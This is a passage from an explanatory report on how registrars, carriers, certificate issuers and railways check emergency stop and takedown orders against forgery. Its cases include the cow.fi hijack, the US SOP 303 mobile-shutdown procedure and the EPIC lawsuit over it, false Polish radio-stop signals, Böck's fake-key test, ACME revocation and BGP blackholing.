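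The outage lasted three hours and 53 minutes. Neither company explained how AWS learned of its mistake, although it would have been easy to notice that Kodex's website and portal were offline. The attackers claimed responsibility, and Kodex said they had not reached any customer data or internal systems.

During the few hours the portal was offline, officers who normally used it had to wait or send requests another way, and the obvious alternative for an urgent request is email. An attacker could therefore use a freeze to move requests from a portal that screens them to mailboxes with weaker checks. Nobody has reported that this happened on 1 October.

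### The unanswered dispute over cow.fi

On 14 April 2026, visitors to the cryptocurrency exchange CoW Swap at cow.fi reached a copy of the site, which asked them to approve transactions that emptied their wallets. CoW DAO, the organisation behind the exchange, said in an account quoted by Domain Name Wire that the attacker had posed as a senior contributor and sent false identity papers to Traficom, the Finnish government agency that runs the .fi registry. The attacker had not broken into the exchange's software.

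Unlike the other forgers, this one claimed to be the domain's rightful user and offered no court order or official title. The official authority came from Traficom's dispute procedure. CoW DAO had registered cow.fi through Amazon's Route 53 service, which used the registrar Gandi. When the false papers led to a dispute, the question went to Gandi, which didn't respond, according to CoW DAO. The attacker gained control of the domain.

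CoW DAO earlier said that the registry, Traficom, had accepted forged papers, but *CIP-86* (2026), its proposal to compensate users, named Gandi as the company that the attackers had exploited. If the earlier account is right, Traficom could have prevented the loss by confirming the papers with the project through a known contact, or Gandi could have done so by contesting the claim.

Traficom has good reason to investigate claims that a domain's records are wrong, because Finnish law requires every .fi domain to be in the name of its actual holder. Four days before the attack, Traficom announced in *Over 100 .fi domain names removed due to incorrect holder data* (2026) that it had removed more than 100 domains registered in the names of privacy or proxy services. Njalla holds domains in its own name, which would break that rule, but a forger can also use the rule to make a plausible complaint.

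The attack also depended on silence being treated as consent. Registries and courts must be able to decide a dispute when one side doesn't answer, or anyone could block a decision by not responding. MG Premium won its domains because Kharchenko never appeared in court. But a court normally requires the plaintiff to notify the defendant, and a judge signs the ruling. In the Finnish case, the registrar stayed silent, but it was the exchange that stood to lose the domain.

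An examiner can still reject false evidence. In a 2025 dispute over chafezero.com, a panelist appointed by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) concluded that the people seeking the domain had submitted forged American trademark documents, according to Domain Name Wire's *Complainant uses forged trademark documents in cybersquatting dispute* (2025). A registry that gets no reply from a domain's user could likewise try to reach them another way and examine the documents more closely.

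CoW Swap spotted the problem and began its emergency response within 19 minutes, according to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange CoinEx. CoW Swap told users to stay away from the site and cancel any approvals given after 14:54 UTC, according to The Block's *CoW Swap urges users to pause amid domain hijacking* (2026). The attackers held the domain for about four and a half hours. CoW Swap moved to cow.finance in the meantime and restored service on its original domain after about 26 hours, according to The Cryptonomist's *CoW Swap lost $1.2M in a domain hijack phishing attack* (2026).

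Getting the domain back didn't return the money. CoW DAO estimated the losses at $1.2 million, and its members voted to offer grants to victims, except those who had typed in their wallet's seed phrase, the secret words that give full control of the wallet. One victim in that group said they accounted for about half of the losses.

### Why a transfer is harder to undo

AWS could correct its own mistake because Kodex's domain had never left it. EasyDNS, the registrar for the web service eth.limo, could also correct its mistake after an impostor deceived it three days after the CoW attack. The attacker posed as a member of the eth.limo team, got into eth.limo's account and redirected the domain to other name servers at 2:23 a.m. Eastern time. EasyDNS restored the team's access at 7:49 a.m., according to eth.limo (2026). This was a hijack rather than a freeze, but it took less than five and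 a half hours to reverse because the domain was still at EasyDNS.

Once a domain has moved, the old registrar has to persuade the new one to give it back, and the new one has a customer who claims to own it. The domains in the forged Cologne order left Tucows through the same deception, but Epik returned its domain much faster than Namecheap did, so the owner's recovery depended on the new registrar, which had played no part in the original mistake.

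Recovery can also take months. In October 2025 someone broke into an American energy consultancy's GoDaddy account and moved its domains to another registrar. The following year, the company was still trying to recover them through a proceeding at WIPO (2026). This theft didn't involve a forged order, but an owner whose domains were transferred under one would face the same problem.

These cases suggest what a registrar should do with an urgent order it can't yet confirm, though they are too few to establish typical recovery times. It can lock the domain against transfer at once, which leaves the website running and does little harm to an honest owner. A hold does more damage and needs stronger evidence. A transfer can wait until someone has reached the issuing court. If the site is already being used to steal money, however, a lock won't protect its visitors, so the registrar may have to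 risk a hold before the court replies.

Even a quick correction doesn't reach everyone at once, because computers temporarily store domain lookups and can keep using an old answer. The cryptocurrency project Kintsu warned its visitors about this after recovering its domain in October 2026, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacking Campaign Targets 12 Cryptocurrency Sites as Registrar-Level Compromise Investigated*. Kintsu was one of at least 12 projects that attackers hit over two days. Investigators had not confirmed how the attackers got in, so those cases may not have involved forged documents.

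### What registry lock stops

Most registrars offer a lock against transfers, but the registrar can switch it off, and sometimes so can anyone who gets into the owner's account. A registry lock is set in the registry's own system, which then rejects the registrar's routine commands to change, transfer or delete the domain. To make a change, authorised people at the registrar have to contact the registry through a separate channel. The registry confirms who they are, often requiring more than one person, and unlocks the domain for the requested change.

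With registry lock, a stolen password or one deceived support agent is no longer enough to move a domain. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency service Across said that an attacker had tricked its registrar, Namecheap, and taken control of its domain (EconoTimes, *Across Says Attack Targeting Namecheap Led to Domain Takeover*). Registry lock is meant to stop that sort of attack. It can also prevent a registrar from imposing a hold on its own, because a hold changes the registry's entry.

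Registry lock works less well against a forged court order that convinces the registrar's own management. The registrar's authorised staff would ask the registry to unlock the domain and would pass its identity check, which does not establish whether the order is genuine. At Tucows the compliance department itself handled the domains, so registry lock might have added only a delay, unless the registry also asked to see the order and checked it with the court.

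Registry lock may not protect an owner when the registry itself is deceived. CoW DAO added it to cow.fi after the attack because it hadn't been able to get it through Route 53 before. Domain Name Wire recommended the lock for any important domain but wondered whether someone who could trick a registry into giving up a domain could also trick it into removing the lock. A forger can use the registry's dispute procedure to get around the lock if changes made that way don't have to pass the same manual check as ordinary changes.

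An attacker can also break into the company that runs the domain's name servers and redirect visitors without changing the registry's entry. Despite these gaps, registry lock makes the common attacks harder. Domain Name Wire found in October 2025 that 70 percent of top domains used it.

### Genuine orders that look forged

Registry lock does not protect a domain from a valid order to the registry, and a valid order can look more unusual than a forged one. The Texas order to Verisign concerned motherless.com, a pornography site whose parent company had ignored a lawsuit over the state's age-verification law. A Travis County judge issued the order in June 2026, and the domain was to stay locked until the company posted a $9.14 million bond and began checking visitors' ages, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain name* (2026).

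A reviewer with no other information would have had several reasons to doubt the order. It came from a state court, although American domain seizures usually come from federal authorities. It would take a website offline worldwide over a Texas law, and requiring the owner to put up millions of dollars to get it back could easily look like extortion.

Network operators were surprised too. Tillery (2026) objected on their mailing list, in *New DNS vulnerability*, that the site was Dutch and had no business presence in Texas. Another participant knew of federal seizures going back to 2012 but had not heard of a state court doing the same. Beecher (2026) worried that an owner could lose its .com domain over an alleged violation of any state or local law if the order became a precedent. John Levine told Beecher that the takedown was a "screwup" and set no meaningful precedent, because courts accept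 a plaintiff's claims when the defendant doesn't reply.

The dispute was about whether the court should have issued the order. Its authenticity was easier to establish because the Texas Attorney General had announced it publicly. A recipient can look up such an announcement on the official website without relying on anything in the order. If an order is secret, there is no announcement to check, so the recipient has to ask the court whether it is genuine.

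The forged Cologne order had none of the oddities of the real Texas order, so a reviewer judging by appearance could have accepted the forgery and rejected the real order.

Registrars can still check whether a genuine order applies to them. Aylo (formerly MindGeek) had a court order covering a group of piracy domains and asked the registrar Porkbun to transfer a dozen of them. Porkbun refused because the order covered registries and did not mention registrars, according to TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Porkbun and Other Registrars to Hand Over PornXP Domains*. The court later ordered Porkbun and other registrars to hand the domains over. The refusal delayed a genuine plaintiff, but it kept Porkbun from transferring domains under an order that didn't cover it. The same check would not have protected dark.fail, because the forger in the Cologne case asked the right company for something it could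 do.

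## The US procedure for shutting down mobile networks

In 2006, the United States adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), under which a single federal office checks a request to cut off mobile service and then passes it on to the carriers. Domain registrars, by contrast, can receive orders from any of thousands of courts and must check for themselves whether each order is genuine. The government has kept much of SOP 303 secret, arguing that an impostor who had read it could shut down a network or restore one.

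### Four tunnels in New York

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, American authorities suspected that similar attacks might follow in New York City's tunnels. They had mobile service cut in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels. Cutting the signal may prevent an explosion, because bombers can set off a device by radio, but it also prevents everyone in the area from calling for help.

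The authorities gave the carriers and the public no notice. According to NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, the shutdown caused disorder in government and industry just when people most needed to communicate. NSTAC, the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, is an industry-led group that advises the White House. Without a standard process for such shutdowns, carriers had no agreed way to tell a real order from a false one, so a false phone request that week to shut down service in a fifth tunnel would have sounded convincing.

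The National Coordinating Center (NCC), a joint government and industry office for emergency communications, soon held a teleconference on the need for a process. NSTAC set up a task force on 18 August and approved the task force's recommendations the following January. NSTAC wanted the government to "speak with one voice" and to give carriers "Government-authenticated decisions", so that each carrier would not have to judge for itself whether a caller was a real official.

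SOP 303 followed within weeks. According to NSTAC, the National Communications System, then part of the Department of Homeland Security, approved it on 9 March 2006. James Holzer, who ran the department's freedom-of-information operations, gave the date as 17 March and named a different approving office in a sworn declaration reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Joint Appendix* (2014). Both offices may have approved it.

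### From request to shutdown

NSTAC published an outline of the procedure. A state's homeland security adviser, someone the adviser has designated, or a representative of the federal Homeland Security Operations Center decides whether to cut service. A shutdown can cover an area as small as a tunnel or bridge or as large as a metropolitan area. The NCC authenticates the request, asks the requester questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the carriers in the area. Once the shutdown is no longer needed, the NCC starts a similar process to restore service.

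The outline doesn't specify what happens if the answers don't convince the NCC. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington that later sued for the full text, took the outline to mean that a shutdown needs the NCC's permission. It is also unclear how free a carrier is to refuse. Holzer described SOP 303 as a "unified voluntary process", so the procedure itself apparently doesn't compel anyone, but few carriers would refuse a request from a federal office that had just told them about a bomb.

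The copy that the department released in June 2013 added little. EPIC's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2014) describes it as having seven pages of main text, nearly all blacked out, and 23 pages of appendices. The legible parts included headings for restoration and notification, a few short sentences about fax confirmations and annual reviews, and a list of one emergency agency in each state. The department had removed the names and direct telephone numbers of officials at those agencies.

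These fragments are enough to compare the procedure with the five questions that the recipient of any emergency order has to answer.

The NCC verifies the sender of a shutdown request on the carriers' behalf. It has the contact list needed to call a requester back, though the 2013 copy doesn't show whether it does so. Holzer said that the department updated the names and numbers periodically. Companies that receive police requests have no such list.

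Only a few people can decide to shut down a network. A mayor, police chief or transit manager can't, so the NCC can reject a request from one even if it's genuine. The check is weakest when an adviser delegates the decision, because the NCC then has to know about the delegation. An impostor might find it easier to pose as a new deputy than as an adviser whose voice the NCC's staff recognise.

Changing one line of an order could extend a shutdown from a tunnel to a city. The fax confirmations suggest that the parties exchange something in writing, which would let them compare the wording. But an ordinary fax has no digital signature, and anyone can retype a page with changes and send it on.

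**Is it current?** NSTAC's outline gives no time limit for a shutdown. If shutdowns lapsed after an hour unless an official renewed them, a forged order would do less damage, but the network could also come back on while a bomb squad was still at work. SOP 303 makes restoration a separate decision with a similar process, which is unusually careful for a release instruction. If the checks are equally strict, getting a network restored is as hard as getting it shut down.

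The NCC's questions are meant to establish whether the facts justify a shutdown. According to Holzer, the procedure includes steps for verifying this and also makes decision-makers consider the dangers, such as rescuers and the public losing the ability to call 911. However, the person who wants the shutdown is the one answering the questions. If a hoaxer has convinced a real adviser that there is a bomb in a tunnel, the adviser will pass every identity check and answer sincerely. Only questions about evidence, such as who saw the device and which police unit is on the scene, would have much chance of exposing the hoax.

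SOP 303 has no provision for judicial review before or after a shutdown. Bankston (2012) objected to this and to the lack of any provision for telling the affected phone users or letting them challenge the shutdown. The procedure has no equivalent of the British double-lock on surveillance warrants. The NCC does give each request a second check, but it belongs to the same department as the federal operations centre, one of the possible requesters, so it is better placed to detect an impostor than to refuse a genuine request from that centre.

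### One office in the middle

The main advantage of a central authenticating body is that fewer parties have to recognise each other. If there were 20 carriers, and the 50 state advisers and one federal centre each dealt directly with all of them, they would need 51 × 20, or 1,020, separate ways of checking each other's identity. With the NCC in between, they would need 51 + 20, or 71.

Kodex's portal does much the same for police data requests, but the NCC needs to know only a few dozen legitimate requesters. Requests to shut down a network should also be rare enough for its staff to examine each one closely. The design could suit other high-stakes orders that come from few senders, such as the shutdown orders some people have proposed for AI companies.

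Shutdown requests are rare, so carrier staff get little practice with them. An engineer on the night shift may never have handled one and may not know what a genuine request looks like. Regular drills would help, but an attacker could use them to pass off a false request as an exercise, or to make a carrier dismiss a real one as a drill.

Centralisation also concentrates the risk, because someone who gained control of the NCC's phones or fax machines could reach every carrier at once with the government's apparent endorsement. An impostor could also avoid the NCC's questions by phoning a carrier directly and claiming to be the NCC. The arrangement is therefore only as secure as the carrier's method of recognising the NCC. Calling the NCC back would stop an impostor who was merely pretending to be the NCC, but not one who had taken over its phones.

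The public accounts don't quite agree on who contacts the carriers. In NSTAC's outline, the NCC notifies them. Holzer wrote that SOP 303 lets state officials "directly engage with wireless carriers". Both may be true if the NCC confirms the request first and the state then works out the details with the carriers. But if a carrier is ever willing to act on a state official's call alone, it loses the benefit of the NCC's confirmation.

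### EPIC v. DHS

The lawsuit over SOP 303 grew out of a protest in San Francisco. On 3 July 2011 an officer of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the regional rail system, shot and killed a homeless man named Charles Hill. The officer said Hill had attacked him with a knife. A protest on 11 July disrupted service at several stations, and protesters planned another for 12 August. That day BART officials cut off mobile service inside four stations for three hours.

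Several accounts link this shutdown to SOP 303, but none establishes that BART used it. EPIC's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* argues only that the procedure "should have governed" the decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*, says BART "supposedly used" it. Officials who control the equipment in their own stations can switch it off without asking a carrier, so the NCC has no request to authenticate and SOP 303 provides no protection.

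On 10 July 2012, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the Department of Homeland Security for the full text of the procedure, the list of questions and any guidelines for carrying out a shutdown. *Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013), filed by EPIC, quotes its argument that without this information it was "impossible to have an informed debate" about whether the country needed further shutdown procedures.

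The department replied in August that it could find no such records. Holzer later explained that officials had confused EPIC's request with a similar one for records of particular events in which someone may have activated SOP 303. EPIC appealed within the department and sued in February 2013. When officials searched again that spring, they quickly found the document in the NCC's files.

An American agency must release a record on request unless an exemption applies. The department relied on two exemptions. One covers techniques and procedures for law enforcement investigations or prosecutions. The other covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of "any individual".

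Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington rejected both arguments on 12 November 2013. He reasoned that preventing a bombing is not the same as investigating one. The department had replied that an unexploded bomb preserves evidence, but he found this "too little, too late". The department had also cited the danger to anyone who might be near a bomb, which could mean any of roughly 300 million people. Boasberg thought the law required it to be more specific about who was in danger.

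The judge acknowledged that someone could misuse the text if it were published. He pointed out that the government could classify it or ask Congress for a new exemption, and he put his order on hold for an appeal.

The appeals court reversed the ruling on 10 February 2015. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the judges held that the exemption can protect people whom nobody can identify in advance, such as those who happen to be passing a bomb when it goes off. The judges accepted that releasing SOP 303 would create a real danger to such people, and sent the case back for Boasberg to decide whether DHS could release any parts of it separately.

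On 6 July the department released a new version with some passages it had previously withheld. Boasberg compared the released and complete texts in private and ruled four days later that EPIC was entitled to nothing more. EPIC asked the Supreme Court to take the case, still objecting that the department was withholding the reasons for shutting down public telephone service. The court declined on 11 January 2016, according to EPIC's timeline of the case. Boasberg later awarded EPIC $20,145 towards its legal fees.

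The courts ruled on whether the department could withhold the text of SOP 303, but did not test whether an impostor could have used it. The appeals court relied on Holzer's declaration for evidence of that danger. Holzer handled records requests, and he gave no example of anyone trying to impersonate an official under the procedure. His prediction could still be right, because a department that knew of such an attempt might well have kept it out of a public court file.

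### A secret method or a secret key

Holzer predicted that people who had read SOP 303 could copy its verification methods, pose as the officials named in it, and "insert themselves into the process of shutting down or reactivating wireless networks". He thought they would do this to keep a network running so that they could use it to detonate a bomb. The government's case therefore concerns false release instructions as much as false shutdown orders.

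Engineers have long been wary of security that depends on hiding how a system works. Under a principle named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is because people can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole procedure means rewriting it and retraining everyone who uses it.

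SOP 303 was useful only if many people had it. Suppose 100 people have copies, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing or leaking theirs. The chance that at least one copy gets out within ten years is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. These figures are invented, but the risk builds up in the same way for any document that many people keep for years, and a leak might go unnoticed.

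Whether publishing the NCC's checks would help an impostor depends on what they are. If the NCC confirms a request by calling back the adviser's office or asking for a code that changes regularly, an impostor gains little from knowing this. But if it accepts anyone who correctly answers a fixed list of questions, an impostor who has seen the list can prepare, and publishing it would do the harm that Holzer described.

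The government's own papers are unclear about what the questions are for. NSTAC described them as a test of whether a shutdown is necessary, while the Department of Justice's *Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013) calls them "authentication questions". Using the same questions for both purposes would be a mistake, because a well-prepared impostor can describe a bomb threat as fluently as a real official, and perhaps more fluently than an official who has just heard about it.

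The government can reply that a list of questions is itself a kind of secret, like a key or an exam paper. A caller who doesn't know the questions in advance has to improvise, and may hesitate or contradict himself. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a procedure to stay secure if it is published, but doesn't require anyone to publish it. An agency with strong callbacks and changing codes could reasonably keep its questions secret as well.

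That reply is sound, but the list still makes a poor key. A good key is known to few people, differs between users and is easy to change. Everyone who handles requests at the NCC has to know the questions, and anyone who has ever answered them knows them too. Holzer mentioned updates to names and contact details but not to the questions.

Secrecy may have a better justification than stopping impostors. Holzer also warned that the text would show when and how officials carry out a shutdown, which could help a bomber plan around it. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't address this concern, because a callback that can protect the NCC from a false adviser can't stop a bomber from choosing a weapon that doesn't depend on the network.

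EPIC argued for publishing the procedure mainly on grounds of democratic control. A shutdown cuts off lawful protesters along with everyone else, and it blocks calls to 911. The public needs to see the criteria to judge whether officials followed them. The BART shutdown showed that officials could use this power to interrupt a protest, not only to stop a bombing. Publication would also let outside experts look for flaws in the procedure, though EPIC did not rely on that argument.

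The two sides disagreed less than the lawsuit suggests. EPIC never challenged the removal of officials' names and direct numbers, the details most immediately useful to an impostor. In its *Plaintiff's Reply Brief in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013), EPIC argued that the department could at least separate out the shutdown questions and release them. It would be safer to divide the list of questions itself. The government could publish who may order a shutdown, on what grounds, for how long and what review follows, while withholding the contact numbers, the codes and any questions meant to expose an impostor. It would also have to withhold any grounds detailed enough to help a bomber.

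### Who runs it now

It is uncertain whether SOP 303 is still in force in 2026. A presidential order dissolved the National Communications System on 6 July 2012 but required the Department of Homeland Security to keep an organisation that performed the NCC's functions. In June 2013 Holzer wrote that the NCC had drafted the procedure and was the body that implemented it. The department defended the procedure's secrecy in court in 2015, which suggests that it still considered the procedure useful.

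In 2013 the NCC was part of the department's National Protection and Programs Directorate. Congress turned that directorate into the cybersecurity agency CISA in 2018, so CISA is the agency most likely to run the procedure today, if it still exists. The carriers presumably know whether it does, but people who lose service in a tunnel have no easy way to find out whether anyone checked the order.

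## Stop commands that machines obey: railway radio, web certificates and traffic blocking

Under SOP 303, an official's request to shut down a network goes through a staffed office before it reaches the carriers. Other stop commands go straight to equipment that acts on them without human review, so designers have to build any checks into the equipment or the message. The emergency stop on Polish train radios doesn't check the sender, while the automated system for cancelling web certificates requires cryptographic proof. Internet carriers that discard traffic at a customer's request are supposed to check that the customer holds the address in question, but some don't.

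### Polish train brakes

On the night of 25 to 26 August 2023, someone transmitted a false emergency signal near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, and more than 20 trains stopped. The signal, known as radio-stop, triggers the emergency brakes of trains within range. The incident began at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at about 02:00, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*, a Ukrainian news report.

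More false signals stopped trains on Sunday on the line between Warsaw and Białystok. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reported that nearly 100 trains were stopped or delayed over the weekend. On Tuesday another 25 passenger trains halted in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*. By then, police in Białystok had arrested two men over the unauthorised use of the signal. One was a serving police officer, according to *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*, which cited the Polish news agency PAP.

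The design lets anyone with a suitable radio stop a train because checking who sent the order could delay or block a genuine warning. A driver who sees a lorry stuck on a level crossing may have only seconds to warn an oncoming train, which may belong to another company, and a password would be one more thing to forget or mistype. If the radio rejects a genuine warning, people may die, whereas obeying a false one usually just causes a delay. For the same reason, passengers don't have to prove who they are before pulling the emergency handle in a carriage.

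The command's narrow effect also makes the risk easier to accept. Radio-stop can't change signals, switch a train to another track or derail it, according to an expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*. A forger can therefore do no more with it than a driver could. The railway operator, PKP PLK, said the stoppages on 29 August had put no passengers in danger.

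People had exploited this openness for years. The railway recorded several hundred misuses annually and treated them as hooliganism, and Industrial Cyber's expert said the events of August 2023 didn't raise the number above its usual level. He added that a cybersecurity monitoring centre couldn't have detected them, because the signal travels by radio to the locomotive, not over a computer network.

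Poland has been replacing its old train radio with GSM-R, the European railways' version of a mobile phone network. A GSM-R radio normally has to authenticate to the network before it can call anyone, which shuts out a stranger with a walkie-talkie but not an employee with a grudge or a thief with a radio taken from a driver's cab. GSM-R emergency calls also need a working network, which the old signal did not.

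### American end-of-train devices

A missing sender check is much harder to justify when a false command can do more than stop a train. On 10 July 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory about the device at the back of a train that exchanges radio messages with the locomotive. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025), the radio link has weak authentication, so an attacker could send the device brake commands that could stop the train suddenly or make its brakes fail. Brake failure leaves a train in more danger than if it had received no command, whereas Polish radio-stop at least leaves it in a safe state.

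The industry had known about the flaw for 20 years, according to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The flaw is in a protocol that many manufacturers and railroads share, so one company can't easily fix it alone. If a manufacturer changed its devices to verify who sent a command, they would probably stop working with everyone else's. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, said no software fix was planned.

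The Association of American Railroads is pursuing replacement equipment and protocols, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025), a database entry on the flaw. The entry doesn't list the flaw as known to have been exploited. Poland's several hundred misuses a year suggest that this could change if equipment for sending false commands became common.

### Why a leaked key means a 24-hour deadline

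When a browser opens a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a public key. A certificate authority, an issuer that the browser trusts, has signed the file. The site then uses the matching private key, which it keeps secret, to prove that it is the site named in the certificate.

Anyone who copies a site's private key can pose as the site, and browsers will show no warning. Private keys often leak because people accidentally include them in apps, publish them with their source code or leave them on web servers where anyone can download them. The issuer can then revoke the site's certificate by publishing a notice that browsers should no longer trust it.

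Issuers must revoke a web certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that its private key has leaked. This deadline is set in the Baseline Requirements, the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers. Browser makers can enforce the rules by no longer trusting an issuer that breaks them, which would make the issuer's certificates nearly useless.

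Revoking a website's certificate acts as a stop order, because visitors whose browsers check for revocation see a security warning instead of the page. A false report of a leaked key could therefore take a business offline, and the issuer is under pressure to act quickly because of the revocation deadline. But unlike a compliance clerk reading a police letter, the issuer can test the evidence mathematically.

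### Böck's forged keys

In 2017 the German journalist Hanno Böck tested whether issuers did so, as he described that year in *How I tricked Symantec with a Fake Private Key*. He registered two domains under a hidden identity and got a certificate for one from Symantec and for the other from Comodo, which he called the two biggest issuers. He made a fake private key for each certificate, posted both keys online and reported them as leaks. To look less suspicious, he included ten real leaked keys he had found, seven for Comodo certificates and three for Symantec ones.

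Comodo replied that something was wrong with the key. Symantec revoked the certificate.

The difference was whether the reviewer multiplied two numbers in the key. In RSA, the type of key Böck used, the public key contains a large number N, which is the product of two prime numbers. The private key contains both N and the two primes. Suppose N is 3,233, which is 61 × 53. A forger can copy 3,233 from the public certificate but doesn't know the primes and has to invent other numbers, such as 47 and 71. The two copies of N match, so a reviewer who only compares them won't detect the forgery, but multiplying 47 by 71 gives 3,337, which shows that the key is fake. In real keys N has hundreds of digits, and no publicly known method can recover the primes from it in a reasonable time.

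Symantec had only compared the two copies of N. Its technical director, Rick Andrews, admitted that the check was incomplete and said the company had corrected it, according to iTnews' *Symantec tricked into revoking SSL certs with fake keys*. Symantec knew of no other customers who had lost certificates this way. Böck had harmed only his own test site, but he thought he could very likely have had other people's certificates revoked.

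Böck tested only two issuers, with one fake key each, so the experiment can't show how common the mistake was among issuers. He also searched for instructions on matching a private key to a certificate, which issuers might have followed, and found that almost all of them recommended the same incomplete comparison, including one of Comodo's own help pages. A function for this check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had the same gap, which its documentation listed under "bugs".

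A reader objected that such guides were written for administrators who had mixed up their own files and had no reason to deceive themselves. Böck answered that a security company's published advice should be safe for anyone who finds it. The reader's point still explains how the error could have spread. Comparing N works well for administrators matching up their own files, but Symantec used it to check evidence from a stranger.

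Symantec also withheld information from the website's owner. As the owner, Böck received an email about a "cancellation request" that didn't mention a leaked key. He then told Symantec, under his real name, that the key was invalid. When he asked again as the owner, support staff still insisted that the key had been compromised. An owner who had seen the evidence could have shown that the key wasn't theirs, just as Njalla might have exposed the forged Cologne order if Tucows had told it.

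The following year the issuers and browser makers changed the rules so that an issuer has to report its findings within 24 hours to both the person who reported the problem and the certificate's owner (CA/Browser Forum, 2018).

### A request that proves itself

A better method is to require the person reporting a leaked key to use that key. This is one of the options in ACME, the protocol websites use to obtain and revoke certificates automatically. *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, 2019) sets out the protocol as the internet standard RFC 8555.

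To revoke a certificate, the requester's software signs a message with a private key and sends it to the issuer's server. The message contains the certificate, a one-time number from the server and the web address the request is going to. The server checks the signature and whether the key is authorized to revoke that certificate, and returns an error if either check fails. The one-time number prevents anyone from reusing an old request.

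ACME accepts a revocation request signed by the account that obtained the certificate, or by any account that has proved control of every domain name in it. The second option helps an owner whose site was hacked by someone who then obtained a certificate for it. According to *Revoking Certificates* (2025) by Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, the owner can prove control by placing a particular value in the domain's records or in a file on its web server. Let's Encrypt requires this proof because "otherwise people could revoke each other's certificates without permission".

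The server must also accept a request signed with the certificate's own private key, and it doesn't need to identify the sender. The owner is entitled to revoke the certificate, and if anyone else can sign with the key, it has leaked and the certificate should be revoked anyway. A thief who signed such a request would only lose the use of the stolen key. Böck's fake keys would have failed this check because they couldn't produce a valid signature.

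This removes most of the judgments that other recipients of emergency orders must make. A signature made with a leaked key is direct evidence of the emergency, which a police officer's email is not.

Proving control of a domain is weaker, because it relies on the registrar and registry. An attacker who holds a domain for a few hours, as happened with cow.fi, can place the required value in its records and pass the test.

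### The current certificate rules

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* (version 2.2.8, which took effect in June 2026) still sets the 24-hour deadline. It covers requests from the certificate's owner and a few technical failures, such as a leaked key or a faulty check of who controlled the domain. The limit is five days for evidence that someone has misused a certificate, or news that a court has taken away the owner's right to a domain name.

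The rules don't allow an issuer to suspend a certificate, and a revoked one stays on the published list at least until its expiry date. An owner whose certificate is revoked by mistake has to get a new one. This is inconvenient, but it means there is no release instruction to forge, so a thief with a leaked key can't trick the issuer into reinstating the certificate.

Certificates also stop working by themselves when they expire. Since March 2026, a new certificate can last at most 200 days, and the maximum will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The rules exempt the shortest-lived certificates from mandatory revocation.

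Even a properly signed revocation request may not take full effect immediately. Let's Encrypt notes that only some browsers check its lists of revoked certificates. Software may keep using a stored answer about a certificate until that answer expires, as Aaron Gable explained in a mailing-list exchange about a leaked key (Han and Gable, 2026, *Revocation method is missing by subCA*). Issuers also have up to 24 hours to publish the revocation.

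Strict deadlines can also force issuers to revoke certificates that are safe. In April 2026 the issuer SSL.com found that it hadn't followed the prescribed method for some of its domain checks. The results were correct, but it still had to revoke and replace the affected certificates, according to its *Compliance Update* (2026).

### Asking a carrier to discard traffic

Internet carriers can act just as automatically on stop commands from networks under attack. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands of computers send junk traffic to one internet address on a network. This traffic can fill the network's connection to its carrier and cut off everything else on the network. The network's operator can then ask the carrier to discard all traffic for that address before it reaches the connection, which is called blackholing.

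Blackholing an address is a last resort, because the carrier discards genuine visitors' traffic along with the junk. This takes the address offline, as the attacker intended, but lets the rest of the network recover.

The request travels over the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can deliver traffic to. The network under attack announces the targeted address with a label attached, and the carrier's routers detect the label and start to discard traffic to that address. Different carriers used different labels until *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defined a standard one.

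Under their rules, a carrier may obey the label only if it has agreed to do so on that connection and the address lies within a block that its neighbour is authorised to announce. Internet exchanges, where many networks connect, can set the same limit on addresses. BKNIX's *Blackholing*, a page of instructions from a Thai exchange, tells members to request blackholes only within their own address space.

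With this limit, the carrier doesn't have to decide whether an attack is real. A customer that is mistaken, or whose router has been hacked, can take only its own addresses offline. The carrier also knows which customer is asking, because the request arrives over a connection the two set up beforehand.

The label doesn't prove that the sender is authorised to block the address, however. King and colleagues warned that networks passing an announcement along can add or alter labels without the recipient being able to detect it. Each carrier therefore has to write and maintain its own filters to check ownership. Soon after the standard appeared, Thomas King asked the developers of a routing program for a simple switch to turn blackholing on. In Snijders (2016), *BLACKHOLE community RFC7999*, King's co-author Job Snijders objected, asking how the software would know whether a neighbour was authorised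 to block an address. He wrote that operators still had to create the filters themselves.

### Where carriers skipped the check

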